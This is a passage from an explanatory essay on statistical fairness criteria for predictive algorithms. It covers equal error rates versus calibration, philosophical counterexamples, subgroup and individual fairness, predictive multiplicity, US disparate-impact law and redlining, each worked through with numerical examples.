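The case for a single threshold is also weaker when resources are scarce. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a programme that pays for rides to court in a city where Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. Spending the budget to get as many people to court as possible brought in 730 more people, but gave Black residents only about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides brought in 710 more. When the researchers asked 144 Americans to choose between policies, only 19% chose the one that brought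 the most people to court. The most popular policy divided rides between groups according to their share of the population.

Comparing error rates is still useful when there is no reason to expect one group to be harder to judge. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers. Differences in risk between the groups cannot explain that gap, and the likely cause was a shortage of recordings of Black speakers.

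### What the best possible model can achieve

A defender of equal error rates might say that gaps in bail or lending also come from poor models. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, by Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, tests this by examining which gaps would remain if a model predicted as well as the recorded features allow. It uses causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects, to represent how two groups' data might differ. The features cause the outcome in some graphs, as smoking causes disease, while in others the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms.

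The table shows what the best model is guaranteed to satisfy in each basic setting. "Equal error rates" here means equal at every threshold.

| Setting | What differs between the groups | Best model without group membership | Best model with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each feature is | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Outcome shift | Risk among people with the same features | Neither | Calibrated |
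| Label shift | How common the outcome is | Equal error rates | Calibrated |
| Presentation shift | Features of people with the same outcome | Neither | Calibrated |

The two lenders with identical statistics are examples of two of these settings. Scenario I, where the lender looked at financial activity, is label shift, and Scenario II, where the lender looked at income, is covariate shift.

The model that predicts best for each group is never guaranteed to have equal error rates, although the rates can match in some datasets, for instance when both groups have the same distribution of risk.

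Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend adding a weighted comparison to the usual one. An analyst picks a variable that might explain the gap, such as the features, the outcome or the score. The analyst then compares a group's performance with that of the whole population, after reweighting the population so that it has the group's distribution of that variable:

T = performance in the group − performance in the reweighted population

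If T is zero, the chosen variable accounts for the difference. In the example with risks of 10%, 60% and 80%, the tool is right about 78% of group A, 86% of group B and 82% of everyone. Counting each person at 10% risk as half a person, each at 60% as one, and each at 80% as zero gives the whole population A's mix of risks. Accuracy is then 78%, the same as in A, so T is zero and the mix of risks explains the gap.

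For the 400 people at 60% risk, the calculation would give zero even if the tool misjudged all of them, because nobody in B is at that risk and so it compares A with itself. Pfohl and colleagues describe the same problem for groups whose features barely overlap, where controlling for the features seems to explain any gap.

Their simulations matched the theory. They also used American census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance, and compared performance across racial and ethnic groups. The recorded features explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, so people with the same recorded features but different ethnicities must have had different chances of being insured.

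A bad model can also pass the weighted comparison. Under covariate shift, a model that ignores group membership and predicts badly still passes when the analyst controls for the features, because it predicts equally badly for similar people in every group. If the outcome affects who is missing from the data, both kinds of comparison can mislead unless the analyst knows how people were selected. Pfohl and colleagues also assume that accurate prediction for every group serves fairness, which a defender of equal error rates may deny.

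### Coins, rooms and essay grades

Showing that equal error rates are costly does not settle whether fairness requires them, since fairness may be worth its price. The philosophical case for requiring them can be put as follows:

1. People with the same true outcome should run the same risk of a wrong decision, whatever their group.
2. A group's error rates measure that risk.
3. Unequal error rates are therefore unfair.

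Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, attacks the conclusion with a counterexample. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms at random. A predictor reads the label, uses it as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

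| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The predictor ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact and could not be more accurate, so Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. Yet it fails ten of the eleven statistical tests Hedden lists, even though the base rates are equal. It passes only calibration, which Hedden considers a plausible requirement of fairness but not a sufficient one. If the predictor is fair, the first premise does not hold in general.

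Long (2020) rejects the second premise in *Fairness in machine learning*, using the example of a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in Section 2, four of them wrongly, so a B is the right grade 80% of the time in both sections. But among students who deserve an A, 10% get a B in Section 1 and 40% do in Section 2.

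Long argues that a student in Section 2 who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake, but not about being in Section 2. The B had a 20% chance of being wrong, the same as in Section 1, so the student has no reason to wish to have been in Section 1. Long concludes that the student has no complaint based on the gap, and that if nobody has such a complaint, the gap does not make the grading unfair.

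The example does not explain why the error rates differ. If the teacher ignores sections, and papers that deserve an A look alike in both, a wrong B is equally likely in each section, as the result for label shift implies. Apart from chance, rates of 10% and 40% can therefore arise only if the good papers in Section 2 are harder to recognize or if the teacher treats the sections differently. If the papers are harder to recognize, the student's paper would have got the same grade in either section, so Long's conclusion holds. But the gap gives the teacher a good reason to find out which explanation is correct.

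Long also argues that a calibrated predictor with one threshold must give a higher false positive rate to the group with the higher base rate. The example at the start of this section is an exception, because B has the higher base rate but the lower false positive rate. A group's false positive rate depends on the shape of its risk distribution as well as the average.

In another of Long's arguments, a government gives cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. If it used the same risk threshold for everyone, Black defendants in Broward County would have a higher false positive rate than white defendants, so a larger share of the Black defendants who would not be rearrested would get the money. Equalizing the rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, and some would lose a benefit that white defendants at the same risk still receive.

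### Replies to the counterexamples

Most of the replies grant that the coin predictor is fair but dispute what follows. Deborah Hellman can also grant this because, as Hedden notes, *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positive to false negative rates as possible evidence of unfairness, not as unfairness itself. Such a difference may reveal that an institution worries less about wrongly flagging one group than another. This evidence can mislead, since the coin predictor treats both rooms alike even though the ratio is 3 in Room A and 1 in Room B. Hedden also accepts that unequal rates can be evidence of unfairness, so the remaining disagreement is about calibration, which Hellman ties more to belief than to fairness.

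Lazar and Stone instead argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that developers must improve a model for disadvantaged groups unless this would disproportionately harm advantaged groups. The coin predictor meets that standard because nobody could improve it. A speech recognizer that fails Black speakers does not meet it if more recordings would fix the problem. Their standard limits the first premise to inequalities that developers could reasonably have reduced. Long also accepts complaints about needless errors, but does not treat the gap between groups as a separate wrong.

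Other philosophers accept the first premise for people but not for coins. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden in which Viganò and colleagues argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose the general principle that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of socially salient but morally arbitrary traits. If a person's actual conduct is what justifies the outcome, this principle requires equal error rates. Under another interpretation, it requires calibration, which usually conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. The dispute is then about what justifies treating people differently, which cannot be settled statistically.

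Long replies that decision-makers do not know how people will behave. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are all known to be short enough for a caving trip, but 30 of them have to stay behind. A fair lottery would give each person a one-in-five chance of missing out, and giving men and women different odds would clearly be unfair. But an organizer who can only estimate heights from people's strides can't hold that lottery. Equalizing the chances of short men and short women would mean excluding women with shorter strides than the men who are allowed to go. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants decision-makers to enforce equal rates, but someone can still regret that short men are wrongly excluded more often and look for a better way to measure height.

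Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, share the intuitions about coins and grades but note that rooms and sections, unlike race or religion, have no social significance. They therefore adapt a case from Fabian Beigang in which a court system counts youth as evidence of guilt in violent crimes. Christians tend to be younger than Muslims in one county and older in another. The same rule produces more false convictions among Christians in the first county and among Muslims in the second. If unequal rates meant bias, the system would be biased against both religions, which Di Bello and colleagues find implausible. A defender of equal rates could accept that result, since a rule may burden different groups in different places.

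In their second case, a jury convicts Black defendants more readily than white ones, but the error rates are equal because prosecutors also bring weaker cases against Black people. Suppose, for example, that 200 white and 500 Black defendants are innocent, and that 100 in each group face evidence that looks serious. The jury convicts 20 of those 100 white defendants and 50 of those 100 Black defendants, and it acquits all the other innocent defendants. The false conviction rate is 10% in both groups because the weak cases add many easy acquittals to the Black total. Among innocent defendants facing serious evidence, however, Black defendants are two and a half times as likely to be convicted as white ones.

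Di Bello and colleagues conclude that equal error rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. They propose forbidding only unequal risks of error that people face because of a protected or socially salient characteristic. This revision of the first premise permits the coin predictor, since moving to another room would not change anyone's score, but rules out the jury's conduct. It may even require decision-makers to use a protected characteristic if doing so equalizes the risks. They developed the principle for criminal trials and leave open how far it applies elsewhere. An auditor would also need causal information, as with the two lenders, to determine why the risks differ.

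### Levelling down

A developer can reach parity by helping the group that the model serves badly or by harming the group that it serves well. In the example with accurate risks, B has the lower rate of both kinds of error. No change of threshold can give A rates as good as B's, so with the existing information only worse decisions about B can produce equalized odds. If the institution leaves A's decisions alone, it has to flag about 75 people in B at 10% risk and clear about 29 at 80%:

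| | Group A | B with one threshold | B with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 22.9% | 12.9% | 22.9% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 15.8% | 20% |
| Errors per 1,000 people | 220 | 140 | 218 |

Group B has 78 more errors, and group A has no fewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers non-comparative complaints, which are about how someone was treated in their own right rather than relative to others. Levelling down removes A's comparative complaint by giving people in B non-comparative ones. It is easier to defend when the groups compete for something scarce, because a place that B loses may then go to A.

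Weerts and colleagues connect the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. A gap in error rates may be a useful warning, but an algorithm that only has to close the gap may do so in ways that undermine fairness. They argue that enforcing a fairness measure can harm the people it was meant to protect.

The main defence of requiring equal error rates is Hardt and colleagues' argument that the requirement gives developers a reason to collect better data. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a higher false positive rate for one group is weak evidence that the information about that group is worse. In the Broward County data, Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate than white defendants, but the AUC was similar, at 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones.

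They also showed that a developer could close the gap by discarding information. They merged larger and larger sets of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave everyone in each set the average risk, while keeping the 25% threshold. As the scores bunched around the average for Black defendants, fewer of them crossed the threshold and their false positive rate fell. By the time it matched the rate for white defendants, the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance, so which of them would be detained was largely a matter of bad luck.

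This is a serious objection to requiring only equal false positive rates. It is a weaker objection to full equalized odds, because scores that poor would also miss many more of the people who do reoffend.

To see how the incentive might work, suppose a new test reveals that 100 of the 400 people in A with a 60% risk actually have no risk, and the other 300 have an 80% risk. With one threshold, false alarms in A fall from 160 to 60 and misses stay at 60. The error rates are still unequal: A's false positive rate is now 8.6%, below B's 12.9%, while its false negative rate is still 20%. But equalized odds would now require the institution to depart from its threshold for only about 45 people, down from 104, so an institution bound by equalized odds would have an extra reason to pay for the test. Most of the benefit to A comes from the test itself, however, and a rule that required better data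 or set a maximum error rate for every group could provide that benefit without harming B.

### Group-specific thresholds in American law

American law limits both explicit group rules and unjustified differences in results. Courts apply heightened scrutiny to government decisions that explicitly depend on race or gender, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call the standard for race notoriously difficult to satisfy. Colleges could still consider race to promote diversity when Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote in 2018. The Supreme Court barred colleges from doing so explicitly in 2023, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that colleges may consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives.

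The doctrine of disparate impact, which applies mainly to employment and housing, forbids practices that burden a protected group without justification, even if the harm is unintended. In the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a company's requirement that workers have a high school diploma to be eligible for promotion, because it excluded many Black employees and had little to do with the job. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the disparity would have been lawful. The doctrine therefore allows unequal error rates when an accurate and relevant standard produces them.

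Courts have sometimes been more willing to allow the use of group membership to estimate risk than to favour a group. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved a risk tool that took gender into account, reasoning that this made it more accurate. The defendant had objected on due process grounds, and the court did not decide whether the tool violated equal protection.

A bill introduced in Idaho in 2019, which never passed, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. Where risks differ between groups, complying would generally have required either less accurate predictions or different thresholds for each group, and rules that explicitly depend on group attract legal scrutiny.

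## Who within a group bears the errors

A law like the one proposed in Idaho compares averages, and a group's average error rate says very little about how the errors fall among its members. Suppose that 100 of the 700 passing students in each group have a disability, and that the college's tool still wrongly flags 70 passing students in each group:

| Passing students wrongly flagged | Group A | Group B |
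|---|---|---|
| With a disability | 10 of 100 (10%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Without a disability | 60 of 600 (10%) | 20 of 600 (3.3%) |
| All | 70 of 700 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |

Both groups have a false positive rate of 10%, but the rate for disabled students in B is 50%, and it could be even higher. If a group's false positive rate is r and a subgroup makes up a share s of its passing students, the subgroup's rate can be as high as r/s. For the disabled students, that is 0.1/(1/7), or 70%. The tool could wrongly flag every member of a subgroup of 70 passing students, and the group's rate would still be 10%.

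### Checking many subgroups

Comparing all students with a disability to all those without would reveal the disparity in this case, since their false positive rates are 30% and 6.7%. But checking one attribute at a time can also miss a disparity. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 70 students without a disability and no disabled students in A, and 50 students without a disability and 20 disabled students in B. The false positive rate is then 10% in both A and B, and also 10% both for students with a disability and for those without. Yet it is 0% for disabled students in A and 20% for disabled students in B.

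*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In the paper's example, a classifier selects all black men and all white women, and no one else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it selects half of each gender and half of each race, but no black women.

Their remedy is to test a large collection of subgroups at once. A classifier passes if every subgroup g in the collection satisfies

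α(g) × |FPR(g) − FPR| ≤ γ

Here α(g) is the share of the whole population that belongs to g and has a negative true outcome, FPR is the overall false positive rate, and γ is the tolerance. In the first example, disabled students in B who pass make up 100 of the 2,000 students, and their false positive rate is 40 percentage points above the overall rate. The product is therefore 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 40 excess false alarms divided by 2,000 students.

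Weighting by size makes the test workable, because nobody can reliably estimate a tiny subgroup's error rate. But it also gives little weight to severe treatment of a few people. If the tool wrongly flagged all ten passing students in a subgroup, the product would be only 0.0045.

The collection of subgroups can't include every possible one, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the subgroup of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit it to subgroups defined by a fairly simple rule on protected attributes, such as a combination of attributes or a weighted sum above a cut-off.

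Even then, the collection can be very large. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. The data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so computation is the greater obstacle. The paper proves that finding a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to learning a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from protected attributes. If the tool flags disabled students in B unusually often, then knowing a student's group and disability helps predict the flag. Conversely, a rule that predicts flags better than always guessing the more common decision identifies a subgroup that the tool treats differently. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always solve this learning problem, even for simple combinations of attributes.

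That result concerns the worst case, and ordinary machine learning often finds such rules in practice. An auditor can take everyone with a negative true outcome, fit a regression that predicts the classifier's decisions from protected attributes alone, and examine the subgroup the regression singles out.

To train a classifier that passes the test, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms, the Learner and the Auditor:

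1. The Learner trains a classifier that makes few errors and avoids penalties for the unfairness found so far.
2. The Auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap, averaged over all the Learner's classifiers up to that point.
3. If the gap exceeds γ, the Auditor adds a penalty for that subgroup, and the Learner trains again.

The method keeps the whole series of classifiers and draws one at random for each decision. A subgroup's error rate is therefore an average over these draws, and the decision about any one person can depend on which classifier is drawn.

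They tried this on data about 1,994 American communities, predicting which ones had high rates of violent crime. The subgroups were defined by 18 attributes, mostly the racial make-up of each community. Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30% of the time. The trained classifiers had error rates from 21%, with no unfairness, down to 12%, with an unfairness of 0.025, or about 50 communities. "No unfairness" here means that none was detected using the regression, which may have missed an unfairly treated subgroup.

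In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on four datasets to equalize false positive rates for each attribute separately. The classifiers often still treated some subgroups defined by combinations of attributes unequally. Subgroup tests can therefore reveal unfairness that single-attribute tests miss. All the results were measured on the training data, and the dataset on student course performance covered only 396 students, so some of the unfairness in its small subgroups could be chance.

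### When a subgroup is too small to judge

Suppose an auditor calls a subgroup's false positive rate too high only if a rate that high would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If the overall rate is 10%, the auditor would need at least 16 false positives in a subgroup of 100 passing students, or four in a subgroup of ten, a rate of 40%. A subgroup of one can never meet this standard, because the tool would wrongly flag that student 10% of the time by chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for demographic parity and concludes that a subgroup of a few people may never provide conclusive evidence of bias, however large the gap.

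Testing many subgroups adds the opposite risk of mistaking chance for unfairness. If the true false-alarm rate is 10% everywhere, a subgroup of ten people still has a 7% chance of three or more false alarms, so about 70 of 1,000 such subgroups would have rates of at least 30% by chance.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. If the estimated gap is 20 points and the confidence interval runs from 5 to 35, the "significant excess" is 5. If the interval includes zero, the significant excess is zero. The paper also trains classifiers with penalties that depend on the strength of the evidence, so that the classifiers don't lose accuracy by correcting gaps that are only noise.

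This protects accuracy but gives the smallest subgroups the least protection. A score of zero can mean either that the tool treats a subgroup well or that the subgroup is too small to tell. Splitting the 164 non-white patients in Anterior's insurance audit by sex and the audit's two age bands would leave about 41 patients and three errors in each subgroup, too few to show much. The auditor would have to collect more data on those patients or read their cases one by one.

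### Similar people, similar chances

Another approach drops groups and compares individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define a classifier as fair if it treats similar people similarly. Their definition has two parts. A metric, d(x, y), gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand, from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are completely different. The classifier, M, gives each person a probability for each possible outcome. Fairness then requires, for every pair of people,

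D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. For a yes-or-no flag, D is simply the difference between the two people's chances of being flagged. If two students are 0.1 apart and one has a 30% chance of a flag, the other's chance must be between 20% and 40%.

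A fixed threshold breaks this rule. Students with scores of 0.499 and 0.501 may be almost identical, but one has no chance of being flagged and the other is certain to be. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the classifier decide at random, with a chance of a flag that rises gradually from one student to the next. The institution can then use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the classifier that best serves its goals among those that satisfy the rule.

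The disability example would violate the condition under most plausible metrics. In group B, the tool flags 50% of passing students with a disability and 3.3% of those without. The condition allows this 47-point gap only if the two sets of students are at least 0.47 apart on average, however the auditor pairs them. The college would have to argue that its passing students with a disability differ from those without one by an average of nearly half the length of the scale.

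Individual fairness doesn't make a classifier accurate. A college that ignored students' records and flagged each student with a probability of 28% would satisfy the condition, but it would wrongly flag 28% of passing students and miss 72% of failing ones. The condition only limits differences in treatment, so accuracy has to come from the institution's own goals.

### Who supplies the metric

The main objection is that someone has to decide how similar any two people are, and most of the dispute about fairness is about that decision. People may disagree, for example, about whether a student with a 60% average who works nights is similar to one with the same average who doesn't. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the assumption that a metric, or measure of similarity, is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator could impose a metric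 or a civil rights organization could propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. They add that lenders and colleges already use metrics, such as credit scores, without calling them that.

In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) start with a model rather than a metric. They work out the metric under which the model is fair, then let people judge whether that metric is reasonable. This judgment matters because, by their first theorem, every model is individually fair if the distance between two people is defined as the difference between the model's outputs for them. A claim of individual fairness is therefore meaningful only when the metric is stated.

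Yeom and Fredrikson avoid this circularity by allowing only simple metrics that add up weighted differences between features. For a linear model, the weights are the sizes of the model's coefficients. Suppose the college's score rises by 0.02 for each absence and by 0.3 for a disability. Under the matching metric, two students who differ only in disability are as far apart as two who differ by 15 absences. A college that had to publish that comparison would struggle to defend it. For neural networks, Yeom and Fredrikson impose a chosen metric by adding random noise to the inputs and averaging the results. In experiments on four datasets, this often reduced accuracy only slightly.

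A third answer asks what should make people count as similar. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, observe that two people can have the same CV although one had to work much harder for it. They borrow a formula from physics, in which force equals mass times acceleration. Mass becomes the disadvantage that held a person back, and acceleration becomes the recent trend in something relevant, such as income. The distance between two people then combines the difference in their effort, E, with the difference in their totals, S:

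d = √(w × (E₁ − E₂)² + (1 − w) × (S₁ − S₂)²)

where w is the weight given to effort.

To find out whether people judge similarity this way, they showed 149 Americans four years of records for pairs of defendants or households. Some pairs had similar trends but different totals, and others the reverse. Participants rated how different each pair was in trend, in total and overall, and then gave each person a fair risk score. The table shows how closely differences in trend and in total tracked the other judgements, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

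| | Trend | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Overall difference, arrests | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Overall difference, income | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Gap in risk scores, arrests | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gap in risk scores, income | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Trends clearly mattered more, but this is weak evidence that people were thinking about effort. Participants may simply have thought that someone whose arrests were falling was less likely to be arrested again. They had also rated the trend just before giving their overall judgement. The records they saw covered only arrests or income, so the experiment tested the acceleration half of the formula but not the disadvantage half.

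The method has trouble measuring disadvantage. The data did not record childhood poverty, so Nguyen and colleagues used race as a proxy, which they call imperfect. They assigned each person the child poverty rate of their racial group, 13% for white and 39% for Black Americans, divided by the highest rate. A Black household therefore gets three times as much credit for effort as a white household with the same income history, even if the white family grew up poor and the Black family did not.

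The formula also doesn't determine which of two households should get the lower risk score. If a Black and a white household had identical incomes that stayed flat for four years, their effort scores would be 0.50 and 0.17, which puts them 0.24 apart with equal weights. The condition then allows a model to give the Black household a risk score up to 24 points lower than the white household's, or up to 24 points higher. Treating the households as less similar allows a larger gap between their scores, but doesn't require the model to reward the one that made more effort.

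### Equally accurate models that disagree

Training usually involves some randomness, so if the college retrained its tool on the same data, the new version might be just as accurate but flag different students. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Two versions with identical confusion matrices could each wrongly flag 70 passing students in group B, with no student flagged by both. The outcome for those 140 students would then depend on which version the college happened to install.

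*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) proves that if each of m models is wrong about a share ε of every group, the share of people who get conflicting predictions can be as high as m × ε, up to 100%. (The lead author is Carol Long, not the philosopher who wrote about the essay grades.) The college's tool is wrong about 16% of students, so every student could get conflicting predictions from seven equally accurate versions.

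Real models overlap much more than that, but making them fairer can make them disagree more. In a student performance task, Long and colleagues trained the same type of classifier with different random seeds, the numbers that start off the random steps in training, and the resulting models mostly agreed. After the researchers adjusted the models to bring the groups' error rates closer together, the models still agreed about roughly half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip.

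The same thing happened with data on 50,000 people who took Brazil's college entrance exam. The interventions cut the average gap in true and false positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. But two of the methods made scores much less stable for half of the test-takers and slightly more stable for the rest. With a third method, the models agreed on 90% of people, so the side effect is avoidable.

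Adding a fairness requirement can leave a developer with more equally good models to choose from. The paper explains this with a classifier that has one threshold. Without the requirement, a single threshold is best. If that threshold violates the requirement, the developer has to move it, and moving it up may work exactly as well as moving it down. People between the two new thresholds get a different decision depending on which one the developer picks.

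Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied a different source of chance, the particular people who happen to be in the training data. They trained 101 models on random resamples of the same data and measured how often two of them agreed about a given person:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

B is the number of models, of which B₁ predict yes and B₀ predict no. Self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. On the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, so at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority about each of them. For nearly a quarter of the defendants, self-consistency was close to 0.5, so the prediction was essentially arbitrary. On average, the models' error rates differed little between racial groups.

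Chance also affects parity tests. Cooper and colleagues found that models trained on the same data could differ radically in their error rates for each group, so a developer who tests only one model may find equal error rates, or a large gap, by luck. When the researchers looked at many models together, the gaps nearly disappeared on most of the standard datasets in fairness research, before any attempt to correct them. Part of that result comes from leaving out the hardest cases, because their method makes no prediction for a person if the models disagree too much.

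Averaging many models is the simplest remedy. In Long and colleagues' experiments, combining 17 models on one dataset and 30 on another brought the variation back to its level before the fairness intervention. The combined models still had similar error rates across groups, but the researchers could not prove that this always holds. Averaging makes a decision repeatable but adds no evidence for it. If 51 models flag a student and 50 don't, a majority vote hides the disagreement.

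Cooper and colleagues prefer that the system abstain. In census data on income, the models were wrong about nearly 40% of the people on whom the system abstained, compared with 8% of the others. But with a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, the simpler version of their method would make no prediction for almost half of the defendants in the COMPAS data. Somebody else then has to decide those cases, and human judges can be inconsistent too.

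### The search for a less discriminatory model

If many models are equally accurate, some probably have smaller gaps between groups. That may matter under the American doctrine of disparate impact. Even if a firm shows that a practice serves a business need, the plaintiff can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve it equally well.

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes an argument by Black and colleagues that multiplicity should change how courts apply this doctrine. They argue that a firm can hardly claim to need one particular model when others would work as well, so it should search for a less discriminatory one before it is sued. The paper calls this a novel interpretation, so it isn't settled law. But according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), a range of federal and state regulators had by then told firms to search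 for such alternatives while developing algorithms.

A duty to search for less discriminatory models needs a stopping point, since a developer can always train one more. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a stopping rule. As the developer retrains, an algorithm calculates an upper limit, correct with high probability, on how much further retraining could reduce the disparity. Once the limit is low enough, the developer can stop and show the calculation to a court. The guarantee covers only retraining, so a new feature or better data might still have reduced the disparity more.

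There is a strong moral case for some search, because the college has no good reason to choose a model that burdens group B more than another that serves the college equally well. But a search can also mislead. If 100 models all have a true gap of 5 points, and sampling error shifts each measured gap by about 2 points, the model with the smallest measured gap will seem to have a gap of about zero. The college should therefore measure the chosen model again on new data. It should also check how errors are distributed within each group, because a search that compares only A with B could select the model that concentrates its errors on disabled students.

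*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that research on multiplicity treats it both as a chance to choose fairer models and as a reason to worry that predictions are arbitrary. Searching for a fairer model gives the college a reason to choose one model over another, but it doesn't remove that worry. If the chosen model flags a student whom most of the others would not, she still loses out for a reason unrelated to her record.

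### Arbitrariness that falls equally on all groups

Arbitrary predictions are a problem if one group gets more of them. Cooper and colleagues measured this disparity as the distance between two groups' distributions of self-consistency. In the census data, the distance between men and women was 0.127, with less consistent predictions for men. In the COMPAS data, the distance between racial groups was only 0.007. It is less clear whether anyone is treated unfairly if a quarter of defendants of every race get effectively random predictions.

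One argument is that random errors can be fair, because a lottery is a fair way to divide something scarce among people with equal claims. Individual fairness also requires some randomness near a threshold. Chance can also spread a burden that would otherwise always fall on the same people. A tool that wrongly flags 70 students at random each year seems fairer than one that wrongly flags the same 70 every year because their records look unusual.

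But a trained model isn't much like a lottery. The draw happens once, when the developer trains the model, and the result applies to every later decision. If the college uses the same model each year, a student with an unchanged record gets the same unlucky result each time, and if other colleges buy the model, she gets it there too. People also face different odds, since some people's predictions are certain and others' are not. And people in a lottery know they are in one, whereas a defendant rated high risk will assume the rating reflects evidence about him.

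Detention isn't a scarce good, so a court has no need to allocate it by chance. If half of the equally accurate models would rate a defendant low risk, the models give the court little reason to detain him, and it can seek more information or release him. If the court detains him anyway, he can complain that it lacked adequate grounds, regardless of how it treats anyone else. Making predictions equally arbitrary for every race would answer a complaint about discrimination, but not this one.

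The strength of that complaint depends on what else the institution could have done. A college that offers a few spare tutoring places to borderline students can let chance decide if it says so. A court has a much weaker excuse for relying on one model when it could easily train 30 and check whether they agree. Cooper and colleagues regard arbitrary decisions as intuitively unfair and as a threat to the legitimacy of automated decisions. An auditor can't detect the problem by comparing error rates or self-consistency across groups, and has to check how consistent the predictions are for each person.

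## The reasons behind a decision

The grounds for a decision can be stable and predictive but still unfair. Suppose the college has two versions of its tool, one that scores students by attendance and one that scores them by postcode. Both versions wrongly flag 70 passing students and miss 90 failing ones in each group, so their error rates are identical. But a student flagged for missing classes can dispute the register or start attending, while a student flagged for her postcode can change her score only by moving house.

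If both versions flag exactly the same students, the grounds plausibly make no difference within a single term to someone who cares only about results. But once a student starts attending more, only the attendance version will change its output. Attendance isn't automatically a fair ground either, since illness or a job may keep a student away.

Courts face a similar question about evidence. Di Bello and colleagues distinguish predictive evidence, such as a violent childhood, which makes a crime more likely, from diagnostic evidence, such as a fingerprint, which the crime leaves behind. Convicting people partly on predictive evidence seems unfair, but the fact that innocent people with the trait run a risk that others don't is not enough to make it so. A size 10 footprint at a burglary also puts only people with size 10 feet at risk, and relying on it is not unfair.

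### Redlining

Redlining is the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse minority applicants without appearing to do so. The bank ignores income and credit history and scores everyone by neighbourhood. Suppose 10% of borrowers in the North and 30% in the South would default, regardless of their group, and the bank refuses anyone with a score above 20%. If the bank used income and credit history, it could see that three quarters of the borrowers in the South have a risk of only 10%, and the rest have a risk of 90%.

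| | Minority applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the North | 200 | 800 |
| Live in the South, all refused | 800 | 200 |
| Refused despite a 10% risk | 600 | 150 |
| Share of would-be repayers refused | 76% | 16% |

The scores are calibrated, because people with the same score default equally often in both groups. The bank gives up profit by refusing 600 creditworthy minority applicants, and Corbett-Davies and Goel treat this as a sign of discrimination. They add that an inexperienced developer who leaves out important features can do the same harm by accident.

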